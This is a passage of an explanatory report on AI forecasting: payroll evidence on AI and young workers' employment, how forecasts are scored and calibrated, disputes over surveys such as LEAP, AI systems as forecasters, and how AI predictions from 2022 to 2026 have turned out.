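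*No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) has the most detailed evidence on whether AI has begun to displace workers. The paper uses payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for about one in six American workers, to compare occupations in which AI can do many of the tasks with occupations in which it can do few. It reports that by June 2026 employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the more exposed occupations was 19% below where it would have been if it had kept pace with the less exposed ones, compared with 15% a year earlier. More experienced workers show no comparable gap.

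The 19% is the gap between more and less exposed occupations, not the share of young workers who lost a job. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT appeared, and June 2026, employment of this age group fell by about 11% in the more exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. Dividing 0.89 by 1.10 gives 0.81, a gap of 19%. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations. The fall in the more exposed ones came mainly from employers hiring fewer young people, and much less from people leaving or losing their jobs.

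Several details fit the idea that AI is the cause. The declines are largest in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them, while employment is flat or rising where AI mainly assists. Employment of young people has fallen in work that relies on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, which language models reproduce well. Employment of experienced workers has risen in jobs that depend on knowledge learned through practice.

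Evidence also supports the rival explanations. The Federal Reserve began raising interest rates in March 2022, and two studies in SIEPR's review found that hiring in exposed occupations started to fall after that but before ChatGPT's release. Technology companies had overhired during the pandemic. Remote work also makes it harder to train beginners. Higher Ed Dive's *The economy is shutting young adults out of career-entry jobs, analysis finds* describes Federal Reserve Bank of New York research in which unemployment in jobs that people can do remotely rose by a percentage point among young workers and fell slightly among older ones. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues accounted for more of these influences, they found no notable decline among young workers until 2024. AI is a more plausible cause of a decline in 2024 than in 2022, when it could do little office work.

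Fortune (2026) quotes Brynjolfsson's reply to his critics: "Whatever it is, it's not going away." The gap has kept widening since interest rates peaked, and it remains when he and his colleagues exclude technology firms and computer occupations. But they do not say that AI caused the gap, and they acknowledge that it shrinks when they account for education, that some of the differences began before generative AI was widely used, and that the gap is larger in ADP's records than in national surveys.

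The best reason to doubt that AI is replacing young workers comes from a Danish study. Karger and colleagues report that Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found a similar decline among young workers in Denmark, but that it was no stronger at firms that had adopted generative AI. If AI were replacing beginners, the decline would probably be largest at those firms. An employer could still stop hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon, and a study of current use would not detect that.

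The pattern also appears in other countries. IBTimes UK's *AI Job Shock Hits Young Workers First* reports that South Korea had 285,000 fewer people aged 15 to 29 in work in June 2026 than four years earlier, and that 94% of the losses were in industries highly exposed to AI. Employment of people in their fifties rose in the same industries, so those industries were not simply shrinking. South Korea also has fewer young people each year, which reduces youth employment even without AI. The article also cites a Goldman Sachs analysis that found call-centre employment 39% below its earlier trend in the United States, 33% below in Canada and 27% below in Germany.

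None of this is yet on the scale of Amodei's forecast. If employment of young Americans in exposed occupations kept falling at its average pace since November 2022, it would be about 22% below its 2022 level by May 2030, when his five years end. To be down by half, it would have to fall by another 44% in less than four years. The comparison is inexact because these occupations include some jobs that few would call white-collar. Still, the decline would have to become several times faster for his forecast to come true, and the payroll data show only that it has continued.

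### Output and employment across the economy

There is little sign of mass job losses among workers as a whole. SIEPR finds that after 2022, unemployment rose by 0.77 percentage points among the fifth of American workers most exposed to AI and by slightly more, 0.85 points, among the least exposed fifth. Recent graduates have fared worse, with an unemployment rate of 5.6% in early 2026, up 1.6 points in three years. In the Census Bureau's survey, only 5% of firms report that AI has changed how many people they employ, and equal numbers report increases and decreases.

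Companies increasingly blame AI for layoffs, but their announcements are poor evidence that AI is the cause. Some hired too many people during the pandemic, and others want to free up money to invest in AI. Another study in the review found that firms that bought AI tools for business use increased employment by 10% over the next two years. That doesn't show that AI creates jobs, because growing firms may be more willing to buy new tools.

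AI makes people more productive at many individual tasks. An AI assistant helped staff at one large call centre resolve 15% more problems per hour. Novices improved by 30%, while the most skilled staff did not improve and the quality of their answers fell slightly. In one experiment, programmers with an AI coding tool finished a task 56% faster. But when researchers gave an AI adviser to small business owners in Kenya, the weaker owners had lower revenue and profits than similar owners without it, because they followed generic advice that did not suit their situation.

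These gains have not clearly reached national productivity statistics, and 80% of executives surveyed by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta said that AI had not yet changed their headcount or productivity. Growth figures can mislead because building AI adds to output even if nobody later benefits from using it. The economist Jason Furman estimated that about half of American growth in the first half of 2025 came from the AI boom, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. That growth came mainly from spending on equipment and software.

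Weak productivity figures do not yet show whether Acemoglu or his critics are right. When firms adopt a major technology, measured productivity can fall at first, because staff spend time reorganising work before the benefits arrive. American companies invested heavily in personal computers in the 1980s, but the returns became visible only in the late 1990s. Weak figures now are consistent with a similar delay before strong growth from AI in the 2030s, but also with no future gain.

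The data also predate the capabilities that people now argue about. The latest payroll figures from Brynjolfsson and colleagues end in June 2026. Agents at OpenAI began to put in more effort than the human staff only after that, and OpenAI had better access to the technology than almost any other employer. If other employers follow, the first effects on hiring would appear in data from 2027 or later.

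## How forecasts are scored, and which cannot be

Dario Amodei's warning about entry-level jobs can be checked against payroll records in 2030, but only if people agree on what he predicted. Forecasters have good methods for scoring a stated probability of a clearly defined event. Many public predictions about AI give no probability or leave the event unclear. Forecasts of AGI are also hard to score because people do not agree on what would count as its arrival.

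### The Brier score

A common measure of accuracy for yes-or-no questions is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

(p − o)²

Here p is the forecast probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A perfect score is 0 and the worst is 1. The score over many questions is the average of the individual scores.

| Forecast | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
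|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 0.01 | 0.81 |

Someone who answers 50% to every question scores 0.25 whatever happens, so a forecaster with a worse average would have done better by doing the same.

The squaring gives forecasters a reason to be honest. If someone believes an event has probability q and states p, their expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is lowest when p equals q. Someone who believes the probability is 20% can expect a score of 0.16 if they state 20% and 0.32 if they state 60%.

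The other part of the formula, q(1 − q), depends on how predictable the event is, so scores on different questions are not comparable. An average of 0.10 would be excellent for forecasts of close elections and poor for forecasts of rain in the Sahara tomorrow. Metaculus therefore compares people who answered the same questions. In the tournament described in *FutureEval Spring Results*, if a yes-or-no question resolves Yes, one forecaster's lead over another is 100 × ln(a/b), where a and b are the probabilities they gave for Yes. A forecast of 60% then beats one of 20% by about 110 points.

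The logarithm matters most for small probabilities. Suppose an event happens after one person gave it a 1% chance and another gave it 0.1%. Their Brier scores are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their logarithmic scores differ by 230 points. People who disagree about whether AGI will arrive very soon often disagree about small probabilities, so the choice of scoring rule can determine who looks wiser afterwards.

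### Calibration

Forecasters are calibrated if events happen as often as their probabilities imply. For example, about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance should happen.

Good calibration alone does not make forecasts very useful. About 70% of the questions on Metaculus resolve No. Someone who knew only that could answer 30% to every question and be almost perfectly calibrated, but their forecasts would not help anyone tell which events were more likely to happen.

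If 30 of 100 questions resolve Yes, a person who always answers 30% gets a Brier score of 0.21. A second person answers 90% on 20 of the questions, of which 18 resolve Yes, and 15% on the other 80, of which 12 resolve Yes. Both are perfectly calibrated, but the second person scores 0.12 because their forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones.

Measuring calibration also takes many questions. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives ten unrelated events an 80% chance each, seven or fewer will happen about one time in three, so seven out of ten is only weak evidence of overconfidence.

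### Ranges and dates

Forecasters often answer questions about quantities with a range. An 80% range should contain the true figure eight times out of ten, but anyone can achieve that by making most of their ranges very wide. A standard scoring rule therefore adds the width of the range to a penalty for missing, and lower scores are better. For an 80% range, the penalty is ten times the distance from the true figure to the nearest end of the range.

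One question in the Metaculus tournament asked for the average American petrol price in April 2026, which turned out to be $4.103 a gallon. A range of $3.60 to $4.00 would have missed by about 10 cents and scored 1.43 (0.40 for its width plus 1.03 for the miss). A range of $2 to $6 would have contained the answer and scored 4.00. Lower scores are better, so the narrow range, which was slightly wrong but much more useful, would have beaten the wide one.

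A date forecast can be treated as a series of yes-or-no questions, one for each year. In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed 170 people in 2012 and 2013, including participants at conferences on AGI and some of the most cited AI researchers. In the median answers, high-level machine intelligence had a 10% chance of arriving by 2022, a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2075.

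No such machine existed by 2022, the first of those dates, so the survey's 10% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.01. That is a good score, but it is weak evidence that the respondents understood AI. A sceptic who gave 1% would have put 99% on this outcome, compared with the survey's 90%, so the outcome favours the sceptic by only 1.1 to 1. It favours the survey over someone who gave 50% by only 1.8 to 1.

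A single event can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If one person gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving by 2030 and another gives it 40%, its arrival by then would be four times as probable under the second forecast as under the first, and its absence would be 1.5 times as probable under the first (90% against 60%). Either result should change how much we trust each forecaster, but neither would prove that either forecast was wrong.

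### Predictions that escape scoring

In December 2024 Elon Musk wrote that it was "increasingly likely" that AI would exceed the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025. Those words fit a rise in probability from 2% to 4% or from 60% to 80%. Researchers can score some vague forecasts by inferring a probability from the wording, but the score then depends partly on how the reader interpreted the words. *Using inferred probabilities to measure the accuracy of imprecise forecasts* applies this method to fourteen documents on complex political subjects.

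Careful wording does not always prevent trouble, even over a few months. Metaculus annulled 30 of the 327 questions in its spring 2026 tournament.

Other predictions have no deadline. Arthur C. Clarke's 1964 prediction that machines would out-think their makers could come true in any year but could never be proved wrong, so he deserves little credit for accuracy if it comes true.

Definitions also change between a forecast and its scoring. Müller and Bostrom defined high-level machine intelligence as able to do "most human professions" at least as well as a typical human. AI Impacts later used the same term for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. Experts in the 2016 survey therefore answered a much harder question than those in the 2012–13 survey, so the change in the headline date from 2040 to 2061 does not by itself show that experts had become 21 years more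 pessimistic. Müller and Bostrom also came to think that they should have specified whether "most" meant most kinds of profession or the professions in which most people work. An AI could meet one of these standards without meeting the other.

People tend to remember predictions that came true. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that one developer of an AI forecaster turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on Kalshi, a prediction market where people bet on events. The return, the sixth-best in Kalshi's history, may well reflect skill, but journalists rarely write about people who bet $35 and lost it.

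With enough forecasters, some will look skilled by luck. ForecastBench, a continuing test of AI forecasting, includes questions for which participants can see the current price on a prediction market. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, checked whether any of 527 forecasters had beaten that price. Even if none could do better than the price, about 26 of them would appear to beat it in an ordinary test with a 5% error rate. After allowing for the number of tests, Dominus found that none had beaten the price.

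Scoring a forecaster fairly requires writing down all the predictions beforehand and scoring every one. For *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster made ten predictions about AI, five with roughly an 80% chance of coming true by the end of the year and five with roughly a 20% chance, and reviewed all ten in August. If those probabilities were right, about four of the first five and one of the others should come true. Five failures out of ten would therefore be a good result, though someone who heard only about the failures would think the forecaster was unreliable.

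Correlated questions make a forecaster's record look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose someone correctly predicts that AI will pass ten coding and mathematics benchmarks by December. One strong new model may have passed all ten, in which case the forecaster was right about little more than that model. If each pair of outcomes has a correlation of 0.5, the ten questions are worth about 1.8 independent ones by a standard formula, 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.5). Metaculus gives some related questions less weight in its tournament for this reason.

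### Armstrong and Sotala's 95 predictions

For years, the best-known evidence against AI forecasters was Armstrong and Sotala's *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (2012), which used a collection of 257 predictions going back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave a time for the arrival of human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, which took some guesswork. If someone had written "during this century", he had to decide whether they meant the end of the century or some time within it.

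The predictions disagreed widely, and gaps of fifty years between experts were common. About a third put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. A date in that range can make a researcher's work seem important, but the researcher may have retired before anyone can check the prediction. The fifteen predictions that had already failed showed much the same pattern. A popular theory that people predict AI will arrive around the end of their own lives fit the data poorly. Only 12 of the 55 predictions that could test it fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

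The paper's most quoted finding was that experts' predictions were no better than other people's, or at least looked the same. It compared 62 "expert" predictions with 33 "non-expert" ones and found that 34% and 39%, respectively, fell in the 16-to-25-year range. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this comparison to a misread spreadsheet. AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* describes the error in detail. The misread column recorded how people had reached their predictions. The 62 "expert" predictions were those based on expert intuition, either the predictor's own or someone else's, so an AI researcher who gave an argument could count as a non-expert. Ray Kurzweil and four others appeared in both groups.

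Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction. Armstrong then sorted the predictions by what the people did:

| Group | 10 to 25 years away | More than 75 years away |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

The groups differ, but there are too few predictions to compare them precisely. People who had chosen to work on AGI expected it much sooner than the rest, but the table can't show whether they knew more or were more hopeful. The preference for dates about twenty years away holds in every group but the last. The AI Impacts surveys only partly fit that pattern. The expected wait for high-level machine intelligence shrank from each survey to the next, so those forecasts did not stay a fixed distance ahead, although the latest wait, 18 years, is suspiciously close to twenty.

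### Short-range skill and AGI

In their April 2026 review for RAND, Sarma and colleagues still cite the finding that expert and non-expert predictions were indistinguishable, but do not mention the correction. Language models drafted most of the review. The researchers checked every reference against its source, but this would not have caught the omission because the quotation is accurate.

Sarma and colleagues point out that nobody has a record of correctly predicting AGI's arrival, because it has not arrived. Forecasters do have records on clearer questions that resolve sooner, such as whether a model will score above 90% on a certain test by a certain date, but someone can be well calibrated on those and badly calibrated on AGI. Sarma and colleagues also note that AI researchers know about AI but not necessarily about forecasting, while superforecasters have the opposite problem. There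 is no evidence about how much weight each group should get.

Forecasting skill may not carry over to distant events, because forecasts get worse as events become more distant. Hindustan Times describes a 2015 study by the psychologist Barbara Mellers and colleagues, which found that superforecasters predicted events 300 days ahead about as accurately as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. But 300 days is less than a tenth of the time from the end of 2024 to 2034.

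Feedback is another reason. According to research that Armstrong and Sotala review, experts perform best at repetitive tasks where they soon learn whether they were right. Someone who forecasts benchmark scores can make dozens of predictions a year and learn from the mistakes, while someone who makes a ten-year forecast of AGI may have to wait the full decade to find out whether it was right.

Benchmark scores also become less informative when they get high. On MMLU, a 2020 test of knowledge in 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored about 43% and human experts about 90%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023. The leading models then bunched together in the high 80s, so their scores barely distinguished them. A forecaster who predicted that rise exactly would have shown a good understanding of how models improve on tests, but not necessarily of how close they were to AGI. Sarma and colleagues point out that an AI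 that exceeds people in 80% of fields could be close to AGI or far from it, depending on what is in the other 20%.

Armstrong and Sotala argue that people can predict progress fairly well when it comes from steady work, but not when it depends on new insight. In 2012 they used the Riemann hypothesis as an example, because nobody could predict when it would be solved. Superforecasters still thought a proof unlikely in 2026, the year it came. A forecaster's good record on benchmark questions is relevant if AGI needs only more computing power and engineering, but it is much weaker evidence if AGI needs an invention, such as a way for models to keep learning from experience.

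Sarma and colleagues rate six kinds of evidence for robustness. They give high ratings to the growth of computing power, the amount of investment and the general shift towards earlier dates. They give a medium rating to the prospect that models will keep improving predictably with scale, and low ratings to specific AGI dates and economic forecasts. The ratings measure how consistent and independent the evidence is, so a high rating doesn't mean that any particular date is accurate.

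Researchers have looked for ways to judge forecasters without waiting decades. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) review several, including personality traits, forecasting behaviour and comparisons with other forecasters. *Psychometric Measurement of Forecasters Using the Wisdom of Crowds* gives two arguments for comparing forecasters with the combined forecast of their peers. Their scores don't depend on luck in how events turn out, and they can be scored before the events happen. The weakness is that someone who is right when everyone else is wrong scores badly until the outcome is known.

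### What the 23% in LEAP's first survey meant

LEAP also relied on the judgement of peers, which caused a dispute. Its first survey, in 2025, described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by the end of 2030. It asked experts to predict what percentage of LEAP panelists would say, at the end of 2030, that each scenario best matched what had happened. On average, experts answered 23% for the rapid scenario and 28% for the slow one. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, at first reported these percentages as the chance that each scenario would happen.

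Critics objected that a share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to get 55% of the vote may think the candidate is almost certain to win. Similarly, one expert might answer 23% because they are sure that about a quarter of the panel will always call progress rapid. Another might answer 23% because they see a 23% chance that progress will be so fast that everyone agrees.

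Even a careful respondent's probability for a scenario can differ from the share of the panel they expect to choose it. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. The average share they should expect is 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. The institute scored squared errors, so 26% is the best answer. If it had scored the size of the error without squaring it, the best answer would have been 10%, the more likely of the two results. Few respondents are likely to have done this calculation in the middle of a long survey, and one superforecaster admitted misreading the question.

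The institute chose the unusual wording because people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and it could not score anyone without an agreed answer. A vote of the panel provides that answer. The institute also argued that the question made stubborn respondents predict what their colleagues would conclude instead of just repeating their own view. These are fair points, but the vote also made the answers harder to interpret.

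In late 2025 the institute corrected its report to say that the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The error affected only one of the 18 questions. The survey was also criticized for offering no option below "slow", which is harder to fix. One critic thought even the slow scenario was very ambitious, while some respondents thought AI had already achieved it, so panelists disagreed about the present as well as the future. A more useful survey would ask experts for their own probabilities and, separately, for their predictions of how the panel would vote.

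### AI systems as forecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best people on questions that resolve within months. In the spring 2026 Metaculus tournament, the combined forecast of ten leading bots finished 1.25 points per question behind that of ten professional forecasters. With 99 shared questions, the true difference could plausibly be anything from a 4.9-point lead for the professionals to a 2.4-point lead for the bots. A year earlier, the bots were 20 points behind. On a yes-or-no question, a 20-point gap means the bots gave the actual outcome about four fifths of the probability the professionals gave it. In 2026, nine of the ten professionals still scored higher than every individual bot.

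In July, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported a similar result on its own test. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth.

Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, disputes how much this proves. Its *Not So Fast* notes that GPT-4.5's forecasts on ForecastBench had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices the model could see, so the model may largely have copied them. The company has a commercial interest in the answer, but Dominus's finding that no forecaster clearly beat the price also suggests that the market questions are a weak test of independent judgement. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), written by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, describes tournament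 wins as "more like exhibition results" than strict contests. The forecaster nevertheless changed his mind during the year and now thinks AI is close to human level.

The same article shows why the AIs forecast so well. For one question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic from Ethiopian government files, and for another it followed Vatican newsletters for news of the Pope's travels. In half an hour it can do research that would take the author a week. This is a huge advantage when the answer depends on facts already published, but the date of AGI can't be looked up.

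Methods that work over a few months could mislead over ten years. Metaculus instructs its own bots to remember that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, because the world usually changes slowly. That is sound advice about most events in the next quarter, but applying it to AGI assumes that the world will keep changing slowly, which is in dispute. Companies also improve their forecasting systems by testing them on past events with later information removed, but they can't do this for the arrival of AGI, which has no past examples.

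Policy questions are also difficult. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that about a year earlier, AIs did significantly worse on conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens. Experts think the AIs have since improved but remain below top superforecasters. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that most of the benchmark's resolved questions have short horizons and plenty of data, while longer-range ones are still open. Neither AI forecasters nor superforecasters have a record on questions like when AGI will arrive, so an AI forecaster's date deserves about as much trust as a superforecaster's.

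### A checklist applied to Amodei's warning

Five questions catch most of the problems with public predictions:

1. What would count as the event, and who decides?
2. By what date must it happen?
3. What probability does the forecaster give it?
4. What would a simple extension of past trends predict?
5. What else has the same person predicted, and do those predictions depend on the same thing?

Amodei warned that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs by May 2030. The deadline is clear, but "entry-level white-collar" has no standard definition. "Eliminate" might mean half as many jobs as in 2025, or half as many as there would have been without AI. Nobody can directly observe how many jobs there would have been without AI.

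He also said "could" and gave no probability. If the jobs disappear, people will remember that he predicted it, and if the jobs remain, he can reply that he only said it was possible.

Amodei's prediction is bold because, at the recent pace, young Americans' employment in exposed occupations would fall by far less than half by the deadline. He would therefore deserve real credit if he were right. His record should also include his statement that powerful AI could arrive as early as 2026. Both predictions depend on how fast AI improves, so they count as less than two independent tests.

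A scorable version might be "In May 2030, ADP's payroll records will show at least 50% fewer workers aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI than in May 2025." It leaves out the cause, which payroll records cannot establish, and still needs a fixed list of occupations and a probability. If Amodei gave it 30%, he would score 0.49 if it happened and 0.09 if it did not. An economist who gave it 3% would score 0.94 or 0.001, respectively.

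## How AI forecasts have turned out so far

Since 2022, several groups have collected AI forecasts and later scored them. Most forecasts underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests and how much money AI companies would earn. But many of the best-known predictions by individuals were too early, as AGI or the end of some occupation did not arrive by the predicted date.

### Forecasts from 2022

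The Forecasting Research Institute, which also runs LEAP, held the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT appeared. The 169 participants were superforecasters and experts on AI, climate change, nuclear weapons or pandemics. They answered short-range and long-range questions and tried to change each other's minds. By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what actually happened on four AI tests:

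| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (knowledge of 57 subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, reached in July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

On average, the experts gave these results a 24.6% chance and the superforecasters 9.7%. Multiplying the ratios for the four tests makes the results about 65 times as probable under the experts' forecasts, but this assumes the tests are independent. Better language models raised scores on all four, so the evidence in the experts' favour is much weaker than 65 to 1.

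Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate. Superforecasters generally expected less change, which hurt their accuracy on AI and helped it on climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against a median forecast of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million.

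Both groups did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, whose typical score would have ranked at about the 3rd percentile of participants. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. The median of everyone's answers was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but still not clearly better than the trend rule. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly, though a forecast of no change would have been badly wrong on the AI tests.

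The institute also found no correlation between participants' accuracy on short-range questions and their views on the risk of a global catastrophe by 2100, including one caused by AI. The next set of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have said by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

### Forecasts for 2025

Forecasters who followed AI closely did much better over a single year. Around the start of 2025, the forecasting project AI Digest asked people to predict AI's progress by December, and 421 took part. The organisers recruited them mainly through a newsletter and posts on X. Most had worked on or studied AI, but usually for five years or less. Half expected HLMI by 2030, and three quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that it would lead to something as bad as human extinction. Epoch AI compared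 their median forecasts with the best scores at the end of the year:

| Benchmark | Best score at the start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems; 1 is the human expert level) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (faults in real software) | 55%, then 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple tasks on a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
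| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics with checkable answers) | 2%, then 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

Two of the benchmarks have two starting scores because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* indicates that about two thirds of participants answered after the announcement. Most participants therefore had to foresee a rise on FrontierMath from 24% to 40%, which is a good forecast but less remarkable than foreseeing a rise from 2%.

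The largest miss was on Cybench, where scores rose by 47 percentage points when forecasters expected 27. Some participants stressed how hard the tasks were and did not extend the existing trend. Others expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because a model that wins hacking competitions might attract regulators. The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was too high, with an expected gain of 16 points over o3's score and an actual gain of 9. That error is smaller in percentage points, at 7 against 20, but the expected and actual gains differ by a factor of about 1.75 on both benchmarks.

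Forecasts of AI's dangers were less accurate. The survey asked whether OpenAI would raise its official risk rating for its models in several areas. The median participant gave a 60% chance for cybersecurity, 65% for models acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of those forecasts is 0.26, slightly worse than answering 50% each time. Many participants thought models were unlikely to devise a truly new biological threat, and as far as Epoch AI knows, they were right. But a model could also reach OpenAI's threshold by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done so.

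Even these enthusiasts underestimated how fast AI companies would grow. Their median forecast for the combined annualised revenue (the current rate of income stated as a yearly figure) of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI was $16 billion, and the result was $30.4 billion. The survey used an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the true one was about $6.4 billion. That explains only part of the error, because many participants expected revenue to double or triple in a year, and tripling the correct figure gives only $19.2 billion.

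Participants overestimated public attention to technology. The median participant expected 2% of Americans to name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem by the end of 2025. The actual share was about 0.6%, up from roughly 0.4% a year earlier. Epoch AI's author thinks some participants just picked a small round number, so this result may be weaker evidence of how they view society than the revenue forecasts are.

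### Forecasts for 2026

Underestimates became more common in 2026, when AI improved faster than even optimists had expected. Benjamin Todd, who had argued in March 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, reviewed his own and other people's forecasts in October 2026. He had joined the LEAP panel in August 2025, so many of his predictions were on record next to those of experts, superforecasters and the public. Todd reports these results, among others:

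| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming), end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Work tasks assisted by AI, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters predicted a score of 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro by 2030. Models came close to 60% four years early. On FrontierMath, however, AI Digest participants were much more optimistic than Todd. They expected 40% by the end of 2025, while he expected only 32% by the end of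 2026. Even people with an unusual interest in AI could therefore disagree by more than a year about the same test.

Todd blames his errors mainly on how he handled the faster AI progress that began in 2024. He did not know whether it would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new trend continued. He also thinks he misread low scores, because a rise from 2% to 4% can reflect as much progress as a rise from 10% to 20%.

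LEAP's forecasts of METR's time horizon fit his explanation closely. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, the panel predicted the length of the longest task that a model would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The best model at the time managed 1.5 hours. The median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that on 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR reported 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. By the end of December, 1.5 hours would grow to 3.4 if the horizon doubled every seven months, as METR originally estimated, and to about 6.4 if it doubled every four months, as more recent data suggested. The experts' answer fits the older trend, whether or not they did this calculation. Todd had forecast 6 hours, which he thought was on track in October.

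By then, superforecasters no longer predicted the slowest progress. They expected models to complete eight-hour tasks 80% of the time by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2037.

Company leaders made the most accurate forecasts in Todd's comparison. He suggests that if they said something would happen in six months, a person who expected it in six to eighteen months would have done well. The wait could therefore be three times as long as the leaders said, so "slightly too optimistic" understates the error in some cases. Todd's own forecast that the leading AI companies would reach $225 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

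His review is informative, but the sample is small and the results are not all independent. He made only five formal forecasts that he could score. Three fell within his range, and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Several of the other questions are correlated, because a better model raises most of the benchmark scores and probably revenue.

### How closely events have followed AI 2027

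A scenario with dated figures can also be scored on pace. In *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026), the AI Futures Project scored its own scenario by dividing the actual rate of progress on each measure by the rate in the scenario. A pace of 50% means that something the scenario expected within six months took a year. The project put the overall pace for 2025 at about 65%.

They reached 65% by grouping predictions into categories and averaging the categories. The fifteen individual predictions have a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. The graders preferred 65% because seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, which was mostly on schedule and which they considered less informative than AI's abilities. They used it in the headline even though a higher figure would have made their own predictions look better.

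The measures differ widely:

| Measure in 2025 | AI 2027 | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's advantage over rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |

The forecasters also concluded that AI had sped up AI research less than they had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated its effect at the start of 2025. Progress on the time horizon was 1.04 times as fast as the central path of their 2025 forecasting model, but only 0.66 times as fast as the curve they had published, which contained an error. Most of their descriptions held up, including their prediction that agents would be unreliable for everyday errands and hard to sell for that purpose, while specialised coding agents began to change programming.

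At 65% of the scenario's pace, the events it sets in 2027 would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The authors pushed this period back to mid-2028 to mid-2030 because they expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly.

Progress then moved closer to the scenario's pace. Lifland and Kokotajlo added a preliminary estimate of 75% in July 2026, and in August Lifland and colleagues put the pace at 70% to 90%. Todd points out that the scenario gave its leading company $38 billion of annualised revenue in September 2026, when Anthropic's was about $65 billion. By November, the group thought AI's effect on the speed of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Anyone who had concluded from the February score that the scenario was too fast would have had to reverse that view within nine months.

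### Solving a famous problem in mathematics

Almost no forecast foresaw what AI did in mathematics in 2026. Several groups had predicted when it would solve one of the Millennium problems or something equally difficult:

| Forecasters | Date of forecast | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers | 2023 | About 2050 |
| AI researchers | December 2024 | About 2054 |
| LEAP experts | 2025 | 20% by 2030, 60% by 2040 |
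| 17 forecasters on Metaculus | June 2026 | December 2035 |

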